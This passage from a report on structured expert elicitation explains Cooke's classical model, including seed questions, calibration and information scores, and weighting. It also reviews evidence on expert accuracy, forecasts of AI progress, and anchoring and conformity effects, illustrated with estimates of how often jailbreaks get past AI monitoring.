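Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework can all run without checking the experts' accuracy. In the classical model, experts answer the real questions alongside seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon know. The organisers then weight each expert by their results on the seed questions.

This assumes that people who judge their uncertainty well on the seed questions will also do so on the real ones, so the choice of seed questions matters a great deal. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) prefer questions about the same subject whose answers will come out shortly after the elicitation. Past results from the same subject or forthcoming results from a neighbouring one are acceptable substitutes, and past results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Trivia is no use because,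 as Colson and Cooke point out, experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, and their scores on them don't predict how they do in their own field.

For the monitoring question, good seed questions might be how many of 200 attempts got past the filter in a company's unpublished test, or how many accounts a developer will report banning for hacking next quarter. Hanea and Nane want seed questions to have the same format as the real ones, and want a specialist or two to help write them. Those specialists can't then serve on the panel, which is a serious drawback when few people understand how a particular developer's monitoring works.

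Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now suggest at least 15 for a panel that meets for a day or more and has up to 35 real questions.

### Scoring calibration

For every question, the expert states three values. They think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest value (the 5th percentile), a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one (the 50th percentile, or median) and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest (the 95th percentile). The three values create four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them with these probabilities:

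p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

A rough check is to count how often the truth falls outside the expert's 90% range. Over ten questions, one miss is about right. Colson and Cooke calculate that an expert whose ranges deserve 90% confidence would still have three or more misses 7% of the time by chance. The chance is about 1% for four or more and 0.2% for five or more.

Cooke's score uses all four intervals, so it can also detect an expert whose ranges are wide enough but whose medians are usually too high or too low. Let N be the number of seed questions and s the shares of true answers that fell into the four intervals. The distance between s and p is

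I(s,p) = Σ s ln(s/p)

where Σ means adding up the four intervals, and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty interval adds zero. The distance is zero when s and p are identical and grows as they move apart. The calibration score is

C = the probability that χ² exceeds 2N × I(s,p)

where χ² is a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom. This is the standard statistical yardstick for how large 2N × I(s,p) would get by chance if the expert's percentages were right. It has three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to one, so any three of them fix the fourth. The calibration score therefore gives the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would match p at least as badly as this one did. High scores are good.

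Take an expert with ten seed questions, one of whose true answers fell below the range, four in the lower half, four in the upper half and one above. The shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), so

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044

Multiplying the unrounded figure by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so the calibration score is 0.83.

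For an overconfident expert with counts of (3, 2, 2, 3), the distance is

I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.751

Multiplied by 20, this comes to 15.0, which a chi-square variable exceeds only about 0.2% of the time.

| True answers in each interval | What happened | 2N × I(s,p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Closest match possible with ten questions | 0.89 | 0.83 |
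| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Every true answer was inside the range | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1, 6, 3 | The expert usually guessed too low | 11.2 | 0.01 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | The ranges were far too narrow | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The table shows that ten questions detect overconfidence much better than excessive caution. An expert whose ranges were far too wide and always contained the true value would still score 0.55, because a well-calibrated expert also has no misses in about a third of such tests.

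Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical ranges and differ only in four of their medians. The first expert has the counts (1, 4, 4, 1) and scores 0.83. The second expert's four medians are exactly right, but the scoring rule counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the lower half. That changes the counts to (1, 6, 2, 1) and cuts the score to 0.39, even though the second expert's medians are more accurate. Hanea and Nane advise treating both experts as well calibrated. But the classical model weights experts in proportion to their calibration scores, so if the two are about equally informative, the first gets about twice the weight.

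The score also assumes that the true answers fall into the intervals independently. Ten seed questions from a single test of one company's monitoring would violate this assumption, because one mistaken belief about that company could cause an expert to miss all ten. A panel on AI safeguards should therefore use seed questions that cover several developers and kinds of attack.

### Information, weights and the cutoff

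An expert could be well calibrated and of no use, for example by always giving ranges so wide that they rule out almost nothing. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a neutral background range. For one question it is

information = Σ p ln(p/r)

where p is again (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and r is the share of the background range that each of the expert's four intervals takes up. The expert's score is the average over all the seed questions.

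For percentages, the background range can be 0 to 100. For other quantities, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's answers and the true value if known, and usually adds 10% at each end. An expert's information score therefore depends partly on the other experts' answers, because one extreme answer widens the range and makes everyone else look more precise. When answers span several orders of magnitude, as estimates of financial losses might, the analyst measures the intervals on a logarithmic scale.

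An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 has an information score of 0.55. Halving the range, to 40, 50 and 60, raises the score to about 1.15. Even a range of 49.5 to 50.5 raises it to only 3.8.

The weight is the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cutoff, α:

weight = C × information if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that they add up to one.

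Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Suppose a cautious expert has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, and an overconfident one has scores of 0.0018 and 3.8. The products are about 0.46 and 0.007. The overconfident expert gave ranges 40 times narrower but would get 1.5% of the total weight, even without a cutoff. To get equal weight, this expert would need an information score of about 250, which would mean narrowing the ranges to about one part in 10^122 of the background. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that this was deliberate. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so information mostly affects the relative weights of experts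 who are about equally well calibrated.

Colson and Cooke report the scores from a study of nine experts on invasive species in North America's Great Lakes. The expert who was most informative on the real questions had a calibration score of about two in a billion and received no weight. The least informative expert had the best calibration score, 0.45, and received 65% of the weight. One other expert received the remaining 35%.

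The cutoff gives experts a reason to be honest. With it, an expert gets the best score they can expect in the long run only by stating what they really believe, so shading an answer to sway the panel doesn't pay. The mathematics doesn't say where the cutoff should be. Cooke lists three options:

- Set it at a conventional statistical level such as 0.05 or 0.01, either of which would exclude the expert who scored 0.002.
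- Set it so low that everyone counts.
- Try every possible level and keep the one at which the combined answer, scored on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, does best.

Choosing the level that does best often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, a single expert received all of it. Hanea and Nane defend this by arguing that the other experts' knowledge is usually already present in the answers that count, and that experts with zero weight still help set the background range. This is statistically reasonable, but it could be hard to explain to a government why a twelve-person panel's severity rating came from one person, particularly if that person worked for the developer.

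Cooke answers such objections with what he calls rational consensus. The parties commit to the scoring method before they see its results, even if they disagree on the answer. In June, for example, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could in principle have accepted the same seed questions and cutoff while expecting opposite results. Studies of past panels can address the separate question of whether the weights predict better than a simple average.

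### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

Once the weights are fixed, there are still two ways to combine the experts' ranges, and they can give very different results. Quantiles are the values that experts state for given probabilities, such as their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The analyst can average these values directly, as in IDEA. In the classical model, the analyst instead turns each expert's values into a full distribution, spreading the probability evenly within each interval, and takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

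F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + …

Here F₁(x) is the first expert's probability that the truth is at most x, and w₁ is that expert's weight.

Hanea and Nane plot two experts on a scale from 0 to 100 whose answers suit the monitoring question. One gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile of 5, 15 and 25. The other gives 40, 50 and 60. If both have equal weight, the two methods produce these results:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that more than 50 in 100 attacks get through |
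|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging quantiles | 22.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 | About 4% |
| Averaging distributions | 5.9 | 34.8 | 59.5 | About 27% |

Averaging the quantiles produces a narrow compromise, with 90% of the probability between 22.5 and 42.5, a range to which each expert assigns less than 14%. Averaging the distributions keeps the disagreement, with one hump around 15 and another around 50. But its median is misleading because it falls between the humps, where neither expert expects the truth to be, so anyone reporting this result should show the whole curve.

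Averaging experts' quantiles makes sense when they have much the same evidence and differ only through random error, because the errors partly cancel and the average is no less certain than the individual estimates. When experts hold rival theories, averaging hides their disagreement, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know about. Disputes about severity are often of this kind. For example, experts may disagree about whether extending a jailbreak would unlock the model's dangerous capabilities. It either would or wouldn't, and a narrow range halfway between the two outcomes would be wrong in both cases.

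Some statisticians favour averaging quantiles because averaged distributions can be very wide. Hemming and colleagues keep quantile averaging as the default in IDEA because it is quick, participants understand it, and the analyst doesn't have to assume the shape of each distribution. They acknowledge that the evidence is now against it. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, equal-weight averages of quantiles had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 cases, while the lowest score for an equal-weight average of distributions was 0.04. Cooke isn't neutral, because his own method averages distributions, but the gap is large.

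If the analyst averages the experts' complete curves with the same weights, both methods give the same mean, so the choice of method doesn't affect a rating based only on the average number of attacks getting through. But it could greatly change a rating that depends on the chance of crossing a threshold, as the 4% and 27% in the example show. The organisers should therefore choose the method before they see any estimates, since anyone who chose it afterwards could also be choosing the severity band.

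## How experts do on questions with known answers

Each panel that uses the classical model records experts' ranges for seed questions, which have known answers, so researchers can check afterwards how well the experts did. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, on subjects including ice sheets, biological agents and invasive fish. The clients included the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security. Panels had between 4 and 21 members, and most answered ten seed questions.

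Only 87 of 320 experts, or 27%, had a calibration score above 0.05. A perfectly calibrated expert would score below that about one time in 20, so if all 320 were perfectly calibrated, about 16 would have scored that low, but 233 did. More than half of the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

These scores measure how well experts judge their own uncertainty. An expert who knows a subject thoroughly and gives good best guesses can still score poorly because their ranges are too narrow. This matters for severity ratings, which often depend on how bad a failure could plausibly get.

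Organisers can't ensure good performance by inviting the most respected people. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' opinions of one another matched their years of experience and their publications, but not their performance. About two-thirds of the 33 panels had at least two experts who scored above 0.05, and about a fifth had none.

Averaging the experts' distributions helps a great deal, even with equal weights. The equal-weight average scored above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies, according to figures in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017). Overconfident experts who disagree put their narrow ranges in different places, so the average covers a wider range than any one expert does. Performance weighting is worth the extra work only if it improves on this simple average.

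### Testing the weights on held-out questions

Weighting experts by performance at first appears to work much better than weighting them equally. Colson and Cooke scored each panel's performance-weighted and equally weighted combinations as if each were another expert. The performance-weighted combination had the higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high.

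This result is weak evidence because it is in-sample, meaning that the analyst used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. If 20 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, the chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right is about two in three. An analyst who weighted people by those guesses would give that person a large share, and the weighted answer would look excellent on those ten tosses but do no better than anyone else's on the next ten. In the classical model, choosing the cutoff that scores best on the seed questions adds to this in-sample advantage.

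The ideal test would check the panel's answers to its real questions against the true values. This is almost never possible, because clients ask experts about quantities that nobody can measure. Researchers later observed the true values in only 2 of 45 older studies and in none of the 33.

Researchers therefore use cross-validation, which holds back some seed questions for the test. With ten seed questions, Colson and Cooke's version works like this:

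1. Set two questions aside.
2. Calculate the experts' scores, the cutoff and the weights from the other eight.
3. Use those weights to combine the experts' answers to the two held-out questions, and score the result.
4. Score the equal-weight combination on the same two questions.
5. Repeat for all 45 possible pairs and compare the average scores.

Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about once in 1,000 times. But the typical advantage shrank from 3.4 times to 1.4 times, so more than half of the apparent gain came from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them.

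The remaining gain came from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, the performance-weighted combinations had about twice the information of the equal-weight ones but only about three-quarters of their calibration score. That trade-off may suit a client who wants a usable range, but a panel deciding whether a jailbreak could plausibly lead to a disaster might prefer the wider range that equal weighting gives.

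Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the analysis to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts again scored below 0.05. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on held-out questions in 42 of the 49 studies, typically by a factor of 1.6. If the results for the first 33 studies were unchanged, it did better in all 16 added studies. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated source would average, but a test on two or three questions has little power to detect a badly calibrated combination.

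### Are the differences between experts only noise?

Weighting experts makes sense only if some really are better than others. The differences in their scores could instead come from tiredness, distraction or luck with the questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers within each panel. A panel of 15, for example, became 15 "scrambled experts". For each question, the first scrambled expert received the answer of a randomly chosen panel member, and each later one drew at random from the answers that were left.

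Shuffling keeps the panel's answers but changes which expert gave each one. If differences between experts are noise, the real panel's scores should be similar to those of its shuffled versions. If some experts are consistently good and others consistently bad, shuffling gives nearly every expert a mix of good and bad answers. The panel's average score then falls, because a few very poor answers are enough to give an expert a very low calibration score, so the good experts lose more than the bad ones gain.

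Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score was above the middle of the shuffled results in 42 of the 49 studies. It was above 95% of the shuffled results in 20 studies, while noise alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that noise alone might explain about a fifth of the studies. This estimate is rough because it treats each study's p-value as the chance that noise explains the result, which a p-value doesn't measure.

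The test is convincing evidence that an expert who gives ranges that are too narrow on one question tends to do the same on others. The test also makes it hard to defend equal weighting by claiming that all the experts are equally good. But it compares only answers to seed questions, so it can't show whether experts have the same habits on other kinds of questions.

### The critics and the replies

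Critics of performance weighting object most strongly to how few questions decide the weights. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) applied the classical model to 58 people who had answered 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The best calibration score anyone achieved was 0.53, out of a possible 0.93, and a single additional answer outside the person's range accounted for the difference.

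Such small differences can determine which experts receive any weight. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

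This instability is a problem in a dispute between a company and a government. In the 33 studies, the method often gave all the weight to one person, so the losing side could easily challenge the result by asking how it would change if one question were left out.

Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting did better when one expert received all the weight. In those cases it typically beat equal weighting by a factor of 2.0 on held-out questions, compared with 1.4 elsewhere. The factor was 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was lower. Performance weighting seems to be most useful when a panel includes an outstanding judge of uncertainty, and of little use otherwise.

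Performance weighting can also do worse than equal weighting. In a study that Colson and Cooke call San Diego, eight experts answered ten seed questions. The performance-weighted combination scored 0.61 in-sample, and the equal-weight combination scored 0.36. On held-out questions, performance weighting got less than half the score of equal weighting. The in-sample scores would not have made this reversal obvious, although the best single expert in the panel performed poorly. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst who sees such a reversal might use equal weights for that study.

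Hemming and colleagues divided their participants into eight groups and compared ways of combining each group's answers. Weighting experts by performance gave narrower ranges than weighting them equally, with little or no difference in calibration. In some groups, the best estimates from the optimised weights were less accurate than those of the group's middle-ranking member. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting can help, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will. They tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, so the real gain was probably smaller than the one they measured.

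Earlier critics left out one seed question at a time. Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies and found that performance weighting did better in nine, a result at least that good being likely to occur by chance about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a clear advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but no significant one when they enlarged the sample to 40.

Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and uses a coin to show why. One expert says that the coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well and deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. Now leave out one tail. The remaining tosses include one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second:

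chance of heads = 4/5 × 0.8 + 1/5 × 0.2 = 0.68

The combination gives the left-out tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head produces the same error in the other direction. Every time, the test removes evidence for the result that the combination is then used to predict.

The arithmetic is right, and it makes the critics' results hard to interpret. But in the same example, one toss moves an expert's weight from a half to four-fifths, which is the instability that critics complain about. Holding back a fifth of the questions reduces the bias but does not remove the instability.

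The software is another reason to be cautious about the older results. Colson and Cooke report that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from the published ones. Colson and Cooke got their own code from Justin Eggstaff, who had tested every possible split of the seed questions in 62 older studies and found performance weighting ahead in 45. After publication, researchers corrected some errors in that code, and its results then matched the standard program's exactly. The evidence for performance weighting is therefore better checked than the evidence against it, though Cooke or his collaborators produced most of the evidence in favour.

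A panel can get much of the benefit without weighting its experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues also measured how far each method's central estimate fell from the truth. Averaging the experts' best guesses, the usual shortcut, typically produced 1.46 times the error of the median of an equally weighted distribution and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted one. These figures suggest that, once the experts had given full ranges, performance weighting reduced the error by only about 12%, even with the advantage of being tested on the same questions used to calculate the weights.

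For one question in that data, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. A few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. A severity panel could make this improvement by asking for ranges and combining the distributions.

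Seed questions take effort to produce. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find enough questions about the reef that would resolve within three to six months, even though scientists monitor it closely. Working remotely may also make experts less accurate. Colson and Cooke note that experts in a large World Health Organization study, which gathered its estimates remotely, did worse than those in the 33 studies, though nobody has isolated the effect of remote work. A panel that had to rate a jailbreak within days would almost certainly work remotely.

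On this evidence, seed questions are useful for a standing panel because they show which members are badly overconfident and whether the combined answer can be trusted. It is harder to justify giving one expert all the weight based on ten questions. Organisers could publish the performance-weighted and equal-weight results together and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

### AI forecasts that have come due

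None of the seed questions in those studies concerned AI. The nearest equivalent is a set of forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The original superforecasters were the most accurate 2% in a contest run by a US intelligence research agency.

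The participants answered questions about the near future and about risks over the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI test results, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results.

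| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
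| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. A low probability for one of these outcomes would prove little, because unlikely things do happen. The four results are also closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because they all resulted from language models improving faster than expected.

The same groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters on both subjects,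 so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about green technology.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially, though the medians still did not beat the trend rule.

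Forecasters made the same error about AI test scores in other exercises. Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the results. Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and some outcomes fell at the far upper end of their forecast ranges. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters still predicted too little progress. Feedback apparently helped the people who knew the field, which is a reason to keep a standing panel and regularly tell its members their scores.

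In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions about AI from the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications. Their forecasts of economic indicators were also slightly high, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Early results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

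The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger exercise that will produce many more scores. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. Few of the survey's questions have come due, but actual outcomes have already passed one forecast and nearly reached another.

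In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

This result is less surprising than it sounds. A reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's post that the hard section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had each solved one, but not always the same one, and together they had solved three. Moving from 14% to 33% took about three more problems. The experts were still wrong about the pace, but the test is too small to measure by how much.

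The following spring, the panel forecast a measure from the research organisation METR, which estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before an AI model's success rate falls below 80%. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that this was already in the range of the groups' median forecasts for the whole year. It exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours.

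The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about a 20% chance that, by 2030, AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics.

The question resolves only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises a solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication, so a correct proof published in 2026 could not count before 2028. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave 2% for 2027, largely because of this rule, and 40% for 2030. Scores on this question will partly reflect whether forecasters read the rules.

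A question about government action had a similar problem. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, two days before the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the ban did not count because the models were already public. If organisers used such a question as a seed, they would score people on a distinction that has little to do with how well they understand governments or AI.

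### Does skill carry over to rare harms?

Seed questions test people on ordinary quantities, but a severity panel has to judge rare harms. The tournament is one of the few studies where researchers could compare the two kinds of judgment, because the same people forecast both near-term events and the long-term risks of catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving the more accurate forecasters more weight would therefore have done little to settle the disagreement over these risks. The result doesn't show that accurate short-range forecasters are bad at judging rare risks, since nobody knows the right answers.

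Rare events cannot easily supply the missing scores either. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening, a second gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. That outcome has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if the first expert is right, and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, if the second is. It is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely if the second expert is right, although their estimates differ tenfold, enough to move a finding by a whole band on a scale like the nuclear regulator's. For the ratio to reach 20 to 1, about 330 questions would have to resolve without a disaster.

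An expert could also score well on a test made up of such questions by always answering that nothing will happen. The rule that assumed no change did well in the tournament partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur. An expert who always gave that answer would badly misjudge a jailbreak that did lead to a catastrophe.

Standard seed questions avoid this problem by asking for ranges of ordinary quantities, but they test only the part of the distribution that people see often. An expert whose 90% ranges are reliable has shown good judgment about values that are exceeded one time in 20. Risks of one in 10,000 lie much further out and usually depend on a chain of events outside ordinary experience.

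The subject of the seed questions also matters. In the tournament, seed questions about AI test scores would have given more weight to the specialists, while questions about hydrogen prices and carbon capture would have given more to the superforecasters. Trivia questions are clearly too remote to help, but Hemming and colleagues point out that nobody knows how close seed questions must be to the subject being judged.

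For this reason, transfer is more plausible for some inputs to a severity rating than for others. Red teams can supply seed questions about how often a jailbreak gets past a filter, in nearly the form a panel would have to answer. The number of attackers who will take up a technique is harder to predict, because it depends on what criminals and governments decide to do. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that expertise in prediction may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on behaviour.

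Financial losses lie in between. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has forecast the losses that cybercrime victims will report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The organisers will know the 2026 total long before 2030, but they won't yet know which of the two forecasts to score. If they also asked for an unconditional forecast, they would have a usable seed question within about a year.

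Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI results on tests of capability, so raising a severity panel's estimates might be right when the panel is judging what a jailbroken model can do. But harm also requires people to adopt a technique and make it work in the world, and the tournament's forecasts of how quickly green technology would get cheaper and spread were too high. If a panel underestimated what the model could do and overestimated how fast attackers would use it, the two errors could partly cancel, and raising the final rating would make it less accurate.

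## Experiments on anchoring, group pressure and discussion

Seed questions measure how well experts judge when they work alone. A panel's rating also depends on what its members see and hear before they settle on a number, such as the developer's rating, a colleague's estimate or the chair's opinion. Psychologists have studied these influences in many experiments, mostly with students but sometimes with professionals working on problems from their own field.

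### Anchoring on a first number

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had participants spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates, although they knew the number was random.

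Judges are a better comparison for a severity panel than people who know little about a subject, who may use any number they are given. Judges have professional training, a penal code and a case file. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews several experiments on them. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and chose a sentence. Those who had seen the higher demand gave longer sentences.

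Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so Birte Englich and two colleagues had junior lawyers produce the demand themselves by rolling dice. The researchers had loaded the dice to give the same two numbers. Although 79% of the lawyers called the demand irrelevant to their decision, it influenced their sentences.

*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes another experiment, in which judges considered a demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The judges who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, about a third of the 22-month gap between the demands. According to Englich, experienced judges differed from junior lawyers only in feeling more certain of their equally biased decisions.

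Other researchers have found the same effect in many legal settings. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In the studies with a control group, anchors shifted judgments by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. If judgments follow a bell curve, a high anchor of that strength moves the typical judgment to about the 72nd percentile of judgments made without an anchor. The true effect may be smaller, because some studies that found no effect appear to have gone unpublished. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis covering many fields, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remained large after correction for unpublished studies.

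Some related claims have not held up. Two large experiments found no effect from numbers that people didn't consciously notice, according to *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a public atlas of replications. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also finds little or no effect from numbers that people just happen to see. The cause of anchoring is uncertain. A popular explanation is that comparing the answer with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, but Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce an important finding behind it.

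A severity panel can therefore probably read a technical report full of numbers without much harm. A proposed rating is more dangerous, because panel members will ask themselves whether it is too high or too low. Telling them to ignore it is unlikely to be enough. The same atlas's entry for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two failed attempts to confirm that warning people about anchoring weakens it.

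Experts might also anchor on their own first estimates, which would make the later rounds of a Delphi exercise much less useful. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 108 computer science researchers who reviewed an invented paper. The control group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method raised a result from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame in which the result rose only to 2.23. After this group had scored the paper, the experimenters falsely told them that a technical fault had frozen the graph, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores.

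The revised scores were about the same as the control group's, so the researchers found no significant sign of anchoring. This is encouraging, but the frozen graph had lowered the reviewers' overall scores only modestly, so the experiment could have missed a small amount of anchoring. The reviewers could also change their minds easily by blaming their low scores on the supposed technical fault. An expert who has publicly called a jailbreak minor may find it harder to revise that judgment.

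### Seeing other people's answers

Conformity means moving towards other people's answers, whether or not those answers are right. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested it on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's answers. They could not talk to one another, and the researchers paid them for accuracy, so they gained nothing by agreeing.

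Seeing others' answers greatly narrowed the spread of estimates but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined answer. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, while the students became more confident. Someone consulting such a group might wrongly take its close agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that seeing others' answers had improved accuracy. They used different statistical tests and a different measure of error. The choice of measure matters because individuals can become more accurate while the group does not:

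average individual error = error of the group's average + spread

All three quantities here use squared distances. Suppose that 40 of every 100 attacks would get past a developer's monitoring, and five experts estimate 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60. Each expert then moves their estimate halfway towards the group's average of 22.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 5, 10, 15, 20, 60 | 13.5, 16, 18.5, 21, 41 |
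| Group's average | 22 | 22 |
| Error of the group's average, squared | 324 | 324 |
| Spread | 386 | 96.5 |
| Average individual error, squared | 710 | 420.5 |

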